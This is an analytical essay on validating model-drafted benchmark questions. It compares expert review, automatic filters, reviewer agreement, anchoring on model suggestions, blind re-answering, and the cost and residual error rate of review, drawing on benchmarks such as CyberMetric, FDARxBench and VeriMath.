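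The lower figure can understate how much a system has to read. A technician looking for the longest waiting time in the turbine manual would have to check every chapter, although a single page might be enough to confirm the answer. The developers make a similar point about questions that span several documents, where definitions in one file can matter even if the marked pages are all in another. For 218 items, the correct answer is that the documents do not contain the information, which no single page can establish. But if the developers had relied on the automatic count, they would have reported four times as many evidence pages per question as the experts could find.

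### CyberMetric: 10,000 items and 200 hours

An earlier example of selective review is *CyberMetric* (Tihanyi, Ferrag and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark on computer security. GPT-3.5 drafted 11,000 multiple-choice questions from more than 100,000 pages of standards, books and research papers. Another model removed 1.7% of them for errors in grammar or meaning, and experts spent over 30 hours removing a further 2.3%. Nobody had yet checked the answers. After some more cleaning, three models checked the answer keys to the remaining 10,470 questions, and experts reviewed the questions that these models flagged. This took more than 200 hours and left exactly 10,000 questions.

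The experts' 200 hours of checking would come to about 69 seconds per question if spread evenly over all 10,470 questions. They could check carefully only because they concentrated on the flagged questions, and Tihanyi and colleagues do not report how many were flagged.

The flagged questions had four kinds of defects. Some had more than one correct answer, and others still referred to a table or chapter that the test-taker would not see. Some answers were out of date. For example, Apache was the most widely used web server in 2015, but by 2024 it was Nginx. The researchers were surprised to find that some respected sources contained wrong information, which they confirmed with several specialists. Checking the answer key against the source passage cannot catch these errors.

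Using models to choose which questions experts read may miss an error in the answer key if the models make the same error. Tihanyi and colleagues give the example of password changes. Security guidelines used to tell people to change their passwords every 30 days, and most models still recommend regular changes, although the US standards agency NIST now advises against them unless there is evidence of a breach. If GPT-3.5 had drafted a question from an old guideline and marked "every 30 days" as correct, the checking models could easily have chosen the same answer, and no expert would have seen the question.

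Tihanyi and colleagues state that experts fully validated two smaller sets, of 80 and 500 items, and most of the full set of 10,000. They estimate that 2–3% of the questions in the full set still have defects, but don't explain how they reached that figure. They also compare scores across the sets, reasoning that a very large drop on the full set would point to wrong answer keys. GPT-4o scored 93.4% on the 500 validated items and 88.9% on all 10,000, while Google's Gemini Pro rose from 85.1% to 87.5%. The researchers attribute the typical drop partly to a larger share of questions on recent guidance in the full set. That is plausible, but the comparison cannot separate the effect of recent guidance from that of wrong keys. An expert check of a few hundred randomly chosen items from the full set would have tested for wrong keys more directly.

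### Experts as writers: LABBench2

Some builders still pay experts to write the questions. For *LABBench2*, a benchmark of biology research tasks, Laurent, Bou and colleagues (2026) hired contractors who had, or were working towards, a PhD in biology or a related field. The contractors wrote nearly all the questions about scientific literature, 735 of them, covering research papers, patents, clinical trials, figures, tables and supplementary files. Another 150 questions, on why a study was unsuitable as evidence, came from published systematic reviews in which panels of experts had recorded why they excluded studies.

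Even questions written by expert contractors went through several rounds of checking and revision by other contractors and the company's own scientists. Reviewers checked that the answer was correct and present in the source, and that the question gave enough information to identify the right document. They also had to consider whether the question could be answered from another source, and whether any other source contradicted the answer.

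That last check is stricter than anything in the rules for TSNBench. It would apply to the turbine item, where the manual gives 20 minutes and a later bulletin gives 30, but a reviewer would still have to know about the bulletin or look for it. Laurent and colleagues describe these instructions in detail, and their account shows that experts can write such a benchmark. But they don't report how many questions reviewers discarded or changed, so their rejection rate can't be compared with the rates for model-written drafts.

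### The records side by side

The table lists these four cases alongside the nuclear-engineering benchmark of Yuchi and colleagues, for which Llama 3 70B drafted some of the questions.

| Benchmark | Drafts | Kept after review | Reviewers | Did reviewers answer before seeing the key? | Items seen by a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSNBench, Debnath and colleagues | 1,326 | 939 (71%) | 5 specialists | No, they judged the drafted key | All |
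| *XL-DocBench* | 3,550 | 2,104 (59%), of which 1,519 released | 194 specialists | They re-answered, but the order is not stated | All released items |
| CyberMetric, Tihanyi and colleagues | 11,000 | 10,000 (91%) | Security experts, number not given | No, they reviewed flagged keys | All in the sets of 80 and 500; "most" of the 10,000 |
| NuclearQAv2, Yuchi and colleagues | Not given | 1,239 released, from all sources | Not described | Not described | Manual screening of the drafted questions |
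| LABBench2, Laurent and colleagues | Written by experts, number not given | 735 literature questions | Contracted and in-house scientists | Not described | All 735 |

The model drafted all 283 of NuclearQAv2's short-answer questions and "some" of its 750 yes-or-no questions, so its share of the whole benchmark could be anywhere from about 23% to 83%. This uncertainty makes it hard to judge whether the hybrid method worked in nuclear engineering.

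### Why a pass rate is not an error rate

A low pass rate in the third column doesn't reliably indicate strict reviewers, nor a high one good drafts. Suppose 300 of 1,000 drafts are faulty. If a panel rejects 290 of the faulty drafts, 10 faulty items remain among the 710 that pass, or 1.4%. If another panel rejects 290 drafts at random, about 213 faulty items remain, or 30%. Both panels would report a pass rate of 71%, the same as TSNBench's. Telling them apart requires measuring how many faults the reviewers miss.

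Tihanyi and colleagues wanted 10,000 questions for CyberMetric and drafted 10% more to allow for losses. The 91% pass rate therefore reflects their plan at least as much as the quality of GPT-3.5's questions.

Pass rates also depend on whether reviewers repair flawed drafts or reject them. Hu and colleagues reviewed 1,036 questions for DRPixelBench, their benchmark on scientific papers, and kept 500 (48%). About one in ten of the 1,036 passed unchanged, so reviewers must have edited roughly 400 of the 500 released questions. If reviewers had rejected every flawed draft, the pass rate would have been about 10%.

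People rejected more than half of these 1,036 questions after they had passed every automatic check, which is strong evidence that the checks were not enough for this benchmark. Hu and colleagues required each question to be answerable from a single page, and TSNBench had no such rule, so the rejections don't show that DRPixelBench's drafts were worse than TSNBench's.

### Whether reviewers see the drafted answer first

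None of the records in the table clearly describes blind re-answering, in which the reviewer answers the question before seeing the drafted key. This is meant to prevent anchoring, the tendency to judge an answer more favorably after seeing it. A reviewer of the turbine item who sees "15 minutes" next to a passage containing those words may simply approve it, while one who has to find the waiting time in the passage is more likely to arrive at 20.

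*Tampered ML* (2026) describes a review of this kind for a task other than question answering from documents. Validators compared two designs for a machine-learning experiment, the original and a version that the developers had deliberately spoiled. They picked the better design without knowing which was which, then learned the intended answer and judged whether the item was valid. When their blind choice matched the intended answer, they judged the item valid in 93% of cases and never invalid. The developers treat a matching blind choice as additional evidence that the label is correct. This is fair, but the 93% is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same person made both judgements and few people will call an item invalid just after getting it right.

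The main argument against blind review is the effort it takes. *RobustMAD* (2026), a benchmark on spotting industrial defects, reports considering blind review to check a model that grades answers. Giving five separate scores to each of 370 answers was judged too tiring for the experts, who instead said whether they agreed with the model's grade. This objection is weaker for multiple-choice items, where a blind answer is a single letter. For a question on a 300-page report, finding the answer independently could take much longer than confirming a page that someone else has marked.

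### What reviewer agreement can and cannot add

When only one person judges an item, nobody can tell how much the result depends on who that person was. Most TSNBench items may have had only one judge, since the rules call for another expert only when a draft remains doubtful. Debnath and colleagues do not report how often their specialists agreed. *XL-DocBench* does not report agreement either, and its 194 reviewers could have applied very different standards.

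The usual statistic for agreement among several reviewers is Fleiss' kappa:

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

P is the share of reviewer pairs that gave the same verdict, and Pₑ is the share expected to agree by chance, given how common each verdict is overall. Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0.

Kappa can mislead when nearly everything passes. For *FinCutBench* (2026), a benchmark of financial knowledge, three experts reviewed 126 final questions that a recent OpenAI model had drafted. On 122 questions all three approved, and on the other four a single expert objected. Of 378 votes, 374 were therefore approvals. This gives P = 0.9788 and Pₑ = 0.9791, so

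κ = (0.9788 − 0.9791) / (1 − 0.9791) ≈ −0.01

The experts agreed almost every time, but their kappa was slightly worse than chance, because with so many approvals, chance alone would produce about the same level of agreement. The developers therefore report the raw agreement as well. They also point out that because the experts rejected no questions, the review cannot show how well the process detects bad ones. The same results could occur if all the questions were good or if the reviewers were lenient.

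A kappa of 0.86 for *LG-Bench* (2026), a life-science benchmark, is more informative. Experts rejected 397 of the 4,153 questions they checked, so the kappa reflects agreement on rejections as well as acceptances. Even so, reviewers who share a misconception will agree on the same wrong judgment.

*KoSimpleQA* (2025), a set of Korean factual questions collected through crowdsourcing platforms, reports an "inter-annotator agreement rate" of 77.48%, but this is a pass rate, the share of questions that survived a cross-check between platforms. Experts then rejected 19% of the surviving questions. That rejection rate doesn't directly measure the hybrid method, because the questions were not drafted by a model from source documents, but it shows that expert review can also remove many questions collected from people.

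### The reasons for rejection

Whether a benchmark needs specialists depends on what kinds of questions they reject. A program can find most duplicates, and a careful non-specialist with the source passage can find many wrong answer keys, but neither is likely to spot a pointless question whose answer is correct.

*LG-Bench*, a life-science benchmark, is one of the few with a count of questions rejected as trivial. Of its 397 rejected questions, 214 (54%) were technically correct but asked about trivial details instead of the paper's main contributions. Experts checked only some of the 10,597 candidates, including those that a committee of models had flagged. If the committee mainly flagged doubtful answers, it would probably have passed over trivial questions with correct answers, so this kind of selective review could leave many trivial questions in the benchmark.

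For DRPixelBench, Hu and colleagues list different main reasons: the drafted answer contradicted the paper, no single page was enough to answer the question, or the answer was too open-ended to grade. A patient reader with some technical background could find many of these faults, but reading a machine-learning paper well enough to dispute an answer key also takes a specialist.

TSNBench's specialists rejected 387 drafts. Debnath and colleagues gave them six grounds for rejection but published only the total, without breaking it down by reason or by the model that generated the draft. The rejected drafts could have been mostly duplicates, mostly wrong or mostly irrelevant. If most were duplicates, a program could have done much of the professors' work, but if most were irrelevant, the professors were indispensable. If most came from one of the three models, the 71% pass rate would reflect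 that model more than drafting with language models in general.

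## Tests of automatic filters and of human reviewers

A pass rate shows how many drafts a check removed, but not whether it removed the right ones. To find out, somebody has to judge the same drafts again, more reliably, and compare the decisions. A few benchmark builders have done this for their automatic filters, usually on a few dozen questions. Human reviewers are harder to test because often nobody better qualified is available to check their work. Much of what we know about them comes from experiments in which people labelled texts with and without a model's suggestions.

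### FDARxBench: three reviewers and a model

Reviewers at the US Food and Drug Administration compare each proposed generic drug with the approved original, using the official drug labels as one of their main sources. *FDARxBench* has 17,223 questions about 700 of these labels. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini wrote most of the drafts and applied the filters. The developers could not ask experts to read every draft, so they tested whether the model could apply the experts' criteria in their place.

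Three FDA reviewers, working from the model's own filtering prompt, rated the same 50 drafts. They answered yes, maybe or no to whether the benchmark should keep each one. The developers counted "maybe" as yes. On average, two reviewers agreed on 88% of the drafts. Chance would have produced about 57% agreement, so Fleiss' kappa is

κ = (0.88 − 0.57) / (1 − 0.57) ≈ 0.72

This is substantial agreement, and the reviewers rejected enough drafts for the figure to mean something.

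The developers then compared the model's decisions with the majority vote of the experts, using two standard measures:

precision = (drafts that both the model and the experts accept) / (all drafts the model keeps)

recall = (drafts that both the model and the experts accept) / (all drafts the experts accept)

The model's precision was 0.76 and its recall 0.97. With 50 drafts, only one set of whole numbers fits these ratios:

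| | Experts accept | Experts reject | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model keeps | 34 | 11 | 45 |
| Model discards | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 35 | 15 | 50 |

The experts accepted 35 of the 50 drafts, or 70%. The model used as a filter almost never discarded a good question, but it kept 11 of the 15 that the experts rejected. Filtering raised the share of acceptable questions to 76%.

The developers also report an F1 score of 0.85. F1 combines precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). The score is only slightly above the 0.82 that keeping all 50 drafts would have achieved. Kappa is more informative here. It is about 0.29 between the model and the expert majority, far below the 0.72 among the experts.

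If the same proportions held in the full benchmark, the experts would reject about 24% of its questions, or about 4,200. This estimate is very rough because a sample of 45 kept drafts is compatible with a rate between about 14% and 39%, and because later filters for correctness and quality may have removed some of the irrelevant questions.

### What the FDA reviewers objected to

One rejected question asks whether long-term use of the painkiller Zorvolex causes cancer in mice. A drug label can answer this, and a model could check the answer against the text. *FDARxBench* explains that the question is a side issue for people using the label and unlikely to affect a decision about the drug. It contrasts this with a question about how food changes the drug's absorption, which matters to anyone who takes Zorvolex and usually has its own section on a label.

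The developers also published ratings of all 50 drafts with the reasons, apparently from a single reviewer. The reviewer rejected a question about a contraceptive's pregnancy rate and how many women left the trial over side effects, because it concerned trial outcomes. Such a question can have a correct answer and pass every check on its answer key, as can the turbine question about which edition the manual replaces.

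Other drafts combined two unrelated true statements. One question was why raloxifene tablets must be kept at room temperature "despite being contraindicated in pregnancy". The reviewer noted that the draft wrongly connected storage with pregnancy but still rated it "partially relevant", so it would count as acceptable in the test. The reviewer rated 12 of the 50 drafts partially relevant and 21 fully relevant. The model kept 45 drafts, so at most 21 of those, less than half, were fully relevant.

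The reviewer was judging relevance, which is also not enough to make a question good. A question about the main use of Epzicom "in the treatment of HIV-1 infection" was rated relevant, with a note that it contains its own answer.

Some of the apparent disagreement with the model may come from questions that the label cannot answer. The benchmark deliberately includes 3,935 of these to test whether a model will respond that the label has no answer. The developers create them by inserting a medical term that does not appear in the label. At least eight of the 17 drafts that this reviewer rejected look like such questions. One asks how often to test the blood clotting of dialysis patients who take an allergy pill. The reviewer rejected it because clotting tests are not relevant to the product, but the developers intended that mismatch. If the model kept several of these questions, its true precision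 as a relevance filter is higher than 0.76. The experts would then be criticizing the type of question, because assessors would never ask such things.

### A strict filter for answer keys

Three annotators with backgrounds in computer science and biomedical data science, not the FDA reviewers, checked the answer keys for a sample of 49 items. The developers compared the annotators' consensus with the results of another model filter, which judged whether the label supported the answer. The published ratios imply that the annotators found 41 of the 49 answers correct. The filter passed 25, of which 24 were correct.

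This filter made the opposite mistake from the relevance filter. It let through only one of eight bad answers but discarded 17 of 41 good ones. *FDARxBench* describes this as intentional, because losing borderline items does less harm than keeping wrong ones. Drafts are easy to generate, so the reasoning is sound as long as the discarded good items resemble the ones that remain. The filter discarded nine of 19 correct answers to questions that needed two sections of the label, so it may remove a larger share of the harder questions.

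The two filters probably differ because the model can judge whether a passage supports an answer from the two texts it is given, but needs knowledge of the job to judge whether an assessor would care about the answer. A prompt that lists nine allowed topics conveys little of that knowledge.

### VeriMath: an automatic verifier and teachers

A filter can also appear to perform well because its results match those of the model that wrote the draft. In *VeriMath*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) used models to generate mathematics assessment questions for the final year of secondary school in Vietnam. The models wrote these questions to fit a curriculum, not from source documents.

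The researchers set 50 requirements, each giving a question format, a learning outcome and a level of difficulty. Two fairly small open models, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b, each worked through all 50. For each one, the model wrote a draft, then received a new prompt telling it to act as a strict mathematics teacher, solve the problem and check the official answer. A draft had to pass this check three times in a row. If it failed, the model could revise it up to three times. Both models produced accepted drafts for 47 of the 50 requirements, or 94%.

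Mathematics educators then reviewed 44 questions from one model and 39 from the other. A question passed if it was correct, matched the learning outcome and scored at least 4 out of 5 for both difficulty level and clarity. The pass rates were 56.8% and 56.4%.

The drop from 94% to 56% overstates the problem for answer keys, because the educators judged about 95% of the questions mathematically correct. Most of the failures came from the level or the presentation, and a question that is too easy for a particular exam could still be good in a benchmark. But about one question in twenty was wrong despite passing three checks. Repeating a check helps if the mistakes are random, but a model that misses an error because it gets the mathematics wrong will probably miss it all three times.

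The real number of faulty items may be higher, because the educators missed at least one fault. One question asks for the plane that passes through a given point and contains a given line. The key is option A, 5x − 2y − 3z = 0, but option C, −5x + 2y + 3z = 0, is the same equation multiplied by −1, so both options are correct. The automatic verifier accepted the question. Two educators rated it mathematically correct and failed it only for clarity, and Nguyen and colleagues list only problems with its formatting and solution steps.

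The researchers call this review blind because the educators did not know which model had written a question, but the educators did see the official answer and the worked solution. An educator who had first solved the problem using the method in that solution would have reached the equation in option C and then found that the key listed A.

### MisleadQA: the candidates that nobody flagged

Builders who have too many candidate questions for a full review often let models decide which ones a person reads, as Tihanyi and colleagues did for CyberMetric. *MISLEADQA* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of such a screening in more detail. Its benchmark tests whether models are misled by statements that are true but apply to a different year, place or person. The researchers built the items from minimum-wage records and existing question datasets, using fixed templates for some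 and the sources' own wording for others. GPT-6 Astra only helped to phrase some of the texts, so the screening results don't measure how often models draft bad questions.

Two models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, checked all 1,100 candidates against six criteria, such as whether the source supports each fact and whether only one option is right. GPT-6 Astra flagged 118 candidates and Claude flagged 239. Both flagged 91 of the same candidates, so 266 had at least one flag. A person examined each of these and kept 155 (58%), excluded 64, marked 44 for revision and set 3 aside for further checks. Overruling the models this often is reasonable for a screening step, since the person had to read only about a quarter of the candidates.

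If the person who overruled the flags was right, those flags show how often the models raised false alarms. The researchers later reopened three of the 155. Any faults that both models missed would be among the 834 candidates without a flag, and Wang and colleagues describe no human check of these at the screening stage.

The researchers later carried out an audit. Six annotators, working in pairs, examined 150 of the 959 items in the main benchmark, and both members of the pair approved 149 of them. Around 84% of the main benchmark had never been flagged, so the sample must have included many unflagged items. However, the annotators saw the correct answers and were told to assume that the source facts were right. They checked whether the texts followed the design, for instance whether the false statement differed from the true one only in the answer. They would therefore have approved an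 item based on a wrong figure in a source, or one in which the researchers had miscopied a correct figure into every part.

The one problem they found was a question that named Jamie Elliott when the supporting text named James Harry Elliott, and it was unclear whether the two were the same person. Models and hurried readers often overlook this kind of problem. To measure what the screening missed, the researchers could have drawn a random sample from the 834 and had someone check it against the original sources without seeing the drafted answers.

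### Anchoring on a model's suggestion

All of these tests treat human judgement as the standard, but anchoring can distort that judgement. In 1974, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described how people who start from a given value tend to end up too close to it, even if the value is arbitrary. A suggested label or answer also changes how people decide. They can ask whether the suggestion is acceptable and consider alternatives only if it isn't, whereas without one they have to compare the possibilities.

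*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested how seeing labels from GPT-4 affected the labelling of 410 online workers. The workers labelled excerpts from conversations about health and vaccination in New York, using 20 labels for themes such as mistrust of vaccines or the influence of family. Five people labelled each of 200 excerpts, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it. One group worked without help. The other three groups saw GPT-4's labels as a plain list, a list marked as coming from AI, or highlighted choices in the form.

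The workers' majority labels overlapped with GPT-4's by 40% without help and by 81% to 87% with suggestions. The share of cases in which all five workers agreed with GPT-4 rose from 8% to 38% when the form highlighted the model's choices. The effect on some labels was large. The group without help found four excerpts in which people based their vaccine decisions on data, while a group that saw GPT-4's list found 19.

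The researchers then graded GPT-4 against the workers' labels. The same GPT-4 labels had an average F1 score of 0.47 against labels from the unaided group and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen GPT-4's suggestions. Llama 3.1 70B's score rose about as much when the researchers graded it against labels from people who had seen Llama's suggestions. A benchmark whose reviewers approve answer keys that a model drafted could inflate that model's score in the same way.

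GPT-4's suggestions did not save time either. The unaided workers took 54 seconds per excerpt, and the groups that saw suggestions took 66 to 79 seconds, partly because they also had to rate them. The aided groups did, however, report more confidence in their answers.

### Do experts resist suggestions?

*The LLM Effect* (Choi, Akter and colleagues, 2024) tested whether specialists rely on their own knowledge when they are shown a model's suggestions. Four experts in international policy analysed interviews about AI policy in India. In the first part, two experts drew up a list of topics by themselves, and two did so after seeing GPT-4's list. The unaided pair agreed on 27 topics and the other pair on 12, mostly taken from GPT-4. The four experts then settled on a common list of 20 topics, five of which, including policing and surveillance, were missing from GPT-4's list.

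In the second part, each expert assigned the 20 topics to the paragraphs of two further interviews, one with GPT-4's suggestions and one without. The average kappa between expert and model was 0.44 without suggestions and 0.72 with them, and it rose for all four experts. The experts also worked faster with suggestions, at 225 words a minute instead of 96, excluding one expert who was repeatedly interrupted.

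Choi and colleagues conclude that the suggestions anchored the experts. The size of the effect is uncertain because there were only four experts, and each saw different interviews with help than without. The significance test treats about 176 paragraphs as separate pieces of evidence, which overstates the certainty of a result based on four people. Some of the extra agreement may also have come from experts noticing topics they would otherwise have overlooked. Without independent correct answers, the study cannot distinguish this from experts accepting mistakes.

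The first part is a clearer warning for benchmark builders. The experts given GPT-4's list mostly grouped or removed topics and rarely added new ones. The specialists who reviewed TSNBench's drafts also worked from model output, and they could not add calculations that no model had drafted.

### A German study with better results

A test with known right answers can show whether suggested labels make people more or less accurate. For *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media*, Beck, Lee and colleagues (2021) ran one with 21 social science students. The students decided whether each tweet supported, opposed or neutrally mentioned the government's pandemic measures, or was unrelated to them. One group saw no suggestions, another saw suggestions from a model trained on 200 tweets labelled by experts, and the third saw suggestions from the same model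 as the researchers kept retraining it on each student's own labels.

On 60 control tweets, the unaided students agreed with the experts 71% of the time. Agreement was 91% for students who saw suggestions from the fixed model and 83% for those who saw suggestions from the retrained models. Students who saw suggestions also agreed with one another more than the unaided students did.

This shows that good suggestions help, but it barely tests what people do with bad ones. The control tweets came from the same 200 that the researchers had used to build the model, and the fixed model's suggestions matched the experts' labels on 97% of them. Students who accepted every suggestion would therefore have scored 97%, slightly better than the group that scored 91%.

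The new tweets are more informative. The model correctly labelled about 68% of the experts' tweets that the researchers held back to test it. The students with the fixed model accepted 73% of its suggestions in the first round and 72% in the second, so they rejected many suggestions and did not become less careful as they went on. For example, they changed 99 labels from "comment" to "unrelated", often where a tweet mentioned protective measures that had nothing to do with the government. Nobody checked the new tweets against expert labels, though, so the students may have rejected some good suggestions and accepted some bad ones. Beck and colleagues also removed one student from the retrained-model group, who had spent less than a second per tweet and accepted almost everything. Removing this student makes sense for a dataset, but it also excludes the clearest case of blind approval.

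The researchers cite three earlier studies that found no measurable bias in expert annotators who saw automatic suggestions. The studies covered grammatical tagging, clinical trial announcements and the analysis of arguments in specialist fields. Together with the results from Choi's four experts, they suggest that expertise protects people from bias better when the task has definite answers. Identifying the themes of a policy interview takes much more interpretation than deciding whether a word is a noun.

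### From labels to answer keys

None of these experiments had specialists check factual answer keys against a source, so their numbers don't apply directly here. If the answer key gives 15 minutes for the turbine question, a reviewer who reads the passage properly can tell whether that is right. The online workers had no such source to check, and the unaided ones often disagreed with each other. The rise from 40% to over 80% is therefore probably much larger than the effect would be on experts who check clear facts.

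Anchoring could still affect factual review, because reviewers may stop searching once they find something that matches the key. The drafts are also more persuasive than the bare labels in these studies because they often include a fluent explanation and a quotation. If most keys are right, a reviewer who has approved a hundred in a row has little reason to stay alert.

Other parts of the review are closer to the labelling tasks. Even with the source in front of them, reviewers must use judgement to decide whether a second option is also defensible, or whether a technician would need to know something. I expect the labelling results to apply best to these decisions. The plane question with two right answers is a single case, but it fits this pattern, since two educators checked the official answer and apparently did not compare it with the other options.

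### Approving a key or answering first

Suppose the draft of the turbine item wrongly marks 15 minutes as correct. A reviewer who approves keys would work like this:

1. Read the question, the options and the marked answer, 15 minutes.
2. Look in the passage for support.
3. Find the words "a waiting time of 15 minutes".
4. Accept the item, unless something else in the passage raises a doubt.

In blind re-answering, the order changes:

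1. Read the question and the options without the key.
2. Look in the passage for the waiting time and find 20 minutes.
3. Write down the answer, along with any other option that seems defensible.
4. Compare it with the key, see the mismatch and pass the item to someone who can resolve it.

The first reviewer could also have caught the error by reading the whole passage. The second cannot easily avoid catching it, because nothing in the task points to 15 minutes. This reasoning suggests how the two methods would deal with the five versions of the turbine item:

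| Version of the turbine item | Approving a shown key | Blind re-answering |
|---|---|---|
| The key says 15 minutes | Can pass, because the passage contains the words | Produces a mismatch if the reviewer reads correctly |
| Waiting and checking the gauge are both correct | Passes unless the reviewer tests every option | Produces a mismatch if the reviewer picks the other option or names both |
| Anyone can guess why technicians wait | The reviewer may notice | Easy to notice if the reviewer answers before opening the source |
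| The question asks which edition the manual replaces | Passes unless the reviewer also judges relevance | The same |
| A later bulletin has changed the rule | Passes unless the reviewer knows the bulletin | Passes if the reviewer relies on the passage, but may produce a mismatch if the reviewer first answers from memory |

The last row is a reason to ask specialists each question twice, first from memory and then with the source. An experienced technician might answer "30 minutes" from memory, then see 20 in the manual and remember the bulletin.

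Blind re-answering also gives builders a figure they can publish, such as a 96% match between reviewers' independent answers and the keys. Readers can learn much more from this figure than from an approval rate, because it shows how often the answers differed.

The drawbacks are the extra effort and the reviewers' own mistakes. If 50 of 1,000 items had wrong keys and reviewers found the right answer 95% of the time, they would disagree with nearly all of the 50 wrong keys, but also with about 48 of the 950 correct ones. Somebody would have to resolve almost a hundred mismatches, about half of them caused by reviewer error. Deleting every mismatch instead would remove good items, probably including many of the hardest.

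For long documents, approving an answer key is quicker than writing an independent answer. It also avoids comparing two written answers, which can both be correct but differ in wording or detail. A reviewer who sees the draft's explanation can also correct a faulty step in it, which an independent answer would not reveal.

### Using the model after the person has decided

A model's answer can help a reviewer without anchoring them if it comes after a person has labelled the item. Gao, Monroe and colleagues (2026) used this order for *WhoSaidIt* at the language-learning company Duolingo, citing the studies by Schroeder and Choi as a reason. Their annotators read short sentences in 11 languages and decided what each one reveals about the speaker, such as whether the speaker is an adult, a parent or a vegetarian. One trained annotator per language labelled the sentences without seeing a model's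 answer. A senior expert then reviewed selected cases in which a model's answer differed from the annotator's, along with some random cases, and made the final decision. If a case remained unclear, the annotator's label stood.

Gao and colleagues found that models helped to identify cases people had overlooked and to clarify where a label should apply. For example, an annotator who is thinking about gender can easily miss that a sentence about the speaker's wife implies that the speaker is an adult. However, the models also reacted too readily to surface cues. The study dealt with judgements about speakers, not factual answer keys, so it supports the order of work more than any particular error rate.

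For a question-answering benchmark, the drafted key could serve as the model's label. A specialist would answer first, and a second specialist would see the mismatches with both answers and the passage. This would catch the first specialist's slips as well as errors in the draft. It would still miss any mistake that the specialist and the model share, such as an outdated rule that both have learned. The random checks in Gao's procedure offer some protection against this, if the person doing them has a better source than the one used for the original key.

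## What review costs and how many errors it leaves

A second specialist, or a first one who answers before seeing the key, stops more bad items but needs more paid time. How much accuracy the money buys depends mainly on three quantities:

- v, the share of drafts that are valid
- a, the chance that a reviewer passes a valid draft
- m, the chance that a reviewer passes a defective draft

### The two formulas

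Of all the drafts, a share va is valid and passes, and a share (1 − v)m is defective and passes anyway. Together they make up the pass rate:

p = va + (1 − v)m

The residual error rate is the defective part of what passes:

residual error rate = (1 − v)m / [(1 − v)m + va]

The builder pays for every draft, including those that fail, so

cost per released item = (drafting cost per draft + review cost per draft) / p

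Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are 1,000 drafts and v = 0.7, a = 0.95 and m = 0.2. The reviewer passes 665 of the 700 valid drafts and 60 of the 300 defective ones, so 8.3% of the 725 released items are defective. If a draft costs 10 cents in model fees and a review takes five minutes at $60 an hour, each released item costs $5.10 / 0.725 = $7.03, including 14 cents for drafting.

Better drafts reduce both the cost of review and the errors it leaves. With v = 0.85, roughly the share that annotators judged valid in *YourBench*, the same reviewer leaves 3.6% of items defective. With v = 0.95, that falls to 1.1%, and the cost falls to $5.59. Some builders report drafts that good. Two customs experts rated every drafted question and answer for *Time Present and Time Past* (2026), a benchmark on customs documents that change over time, and 94.89% were correct on the first pass. The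 experts corrected or rewrote the rest, so no items were lost, but about one in twenty took extra time.

A stronger generating model can also reduce review. In *TS-Skill* (2026), which covers time-series data rather than documents, automatic checks sent human reviewers 41.6% of the drafts from the small model Qwen3-8B, but only 14.3% of those from GPT-5.4. The two set-ups also used different checking models, so better drafting may not explain the whole drop.

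The hardest of the three quantities to find out is m, and the pass rate doesn't reveal it. Rearranging the formula for p gives

v = (p − m) / (a − m)

Debnath and colleagues released 939 of 1,326 drafts, so p is 0.708 if revised drafts count as passed. If a is again assumed to be 0.95, 1.9% of the released items would be defective if their specialists passed 5% of defective drafts, and about 25% would be if they passed 40%. A builder could measure m by adding deliberately spoiled drafts to the reviewers' queue and recording the share that pass.

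### Adding a second reviewer

The builder could have a second reviewer, just as good as the first, check the 725 items that passed, and release only those both approve. If the reviewers' mistakes are independent, the second reviewer passes 20% of the 60 remaining defective items, which leaves 12. The valid items fall from 665 to 632. The error rate is then 12 / 644, or 1.9%, and the cost per released item rises to $13.55. The second review costs $3,625, or about $76 for each of the 48 defective items it removes, and it also discards 33 valid items.

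Independence is a generous assumption. Both reviewers see the same drafted answer, and anchoring can pull them towards the same mistake. Let m₂ be the chance that the second reviewer passes a defective draft that the first has already passed. The residual error rate is then

(1 − v)m·m₂ / [(1 − v)m·m₂ + va²]

If the reviewers' mistakes are independent, m₂ equals m, which is 0.2 here. But the defective drafts that the first reviewer accepts are usually persuasive, so m₂ will tend to be higher. At m₂ = 0.5, 4.5% of the released items are defective. In the extreme case, the second reviewer accepts every defective draft that the first accepted, and the rate is 8.7%. This is slightly worse than with one reviewer, because the second has removed only valid items.

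Some builders use a third reviewer to settle disagreements. For *SATA-BENCH* (2025), a set of questions with several correct options, at least two annotators checked each of 1,650 questions, and a third decided when they disagreed. If all three were independent and as good as in the example, this rule would keep more valid items than requiring two approvals, but it would let through more defective ones:

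| Review of 1,000 illustrative drafts | Valid items released | Defective items released | Share defective | Cost per released item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 665 | 60 | 8.3% | $7.03 |
| Two must approve, independent mistakes | 632 | 12 | 1.9% | $13.55 |
| Two must approve, m₂ = 0.5 | 632 | 30 | 4.5% | $13.18 |
| Two, with a third for disagreements | 695 | 31 | 4.3% | $15.03 |

The real annotators were not fully independent. They all saw the original answer and four models' answers, and the third also saw the first two annotators' decisions. The most direct way to keep the same answers from influencing every annotator is to have each one answer the question without seeing any earlier answers. *Double Triangle Annotation* (2026) describes another method, used for labelling historical documents, in which people see two conflicting model outputs and so have no single suggestion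 to accept.

A second round of review can remove many more tasks. For *DeepSynth-Eval* (2026), a benchmark on writing survey articles, six computer scientists reduced 322 drafted tasks to 129 in the first round and to 96 in the second. The second round removed a quarter of the tasks that had passed the first. If each task got one review per round, the experts did 451 reviews, or nearly five for each released task. Losses could be smaller for ordinary items, because these writing tasks with checklists are harder to get right than a question with one answer.

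### What a clean sample proves

When a full second review is too expensive, experts can check a random sample of the finished benchmark. If a share q of all items is defective, the chance of drawing n items without finding a defect is (1 − q)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of q at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05, so q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If experts find no errors in a random sample of n items, the 95% upper bound on the benchmark's error rate is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Fifty clean items are therefore still consistent with an error rate of about 6%, or 600 bad items in a benchmark of 10,000. Lowering the bound to 1% takes 300 clean items. The bound hardly depends on the size of the benchmark, which makes sampling attractive for large ones.

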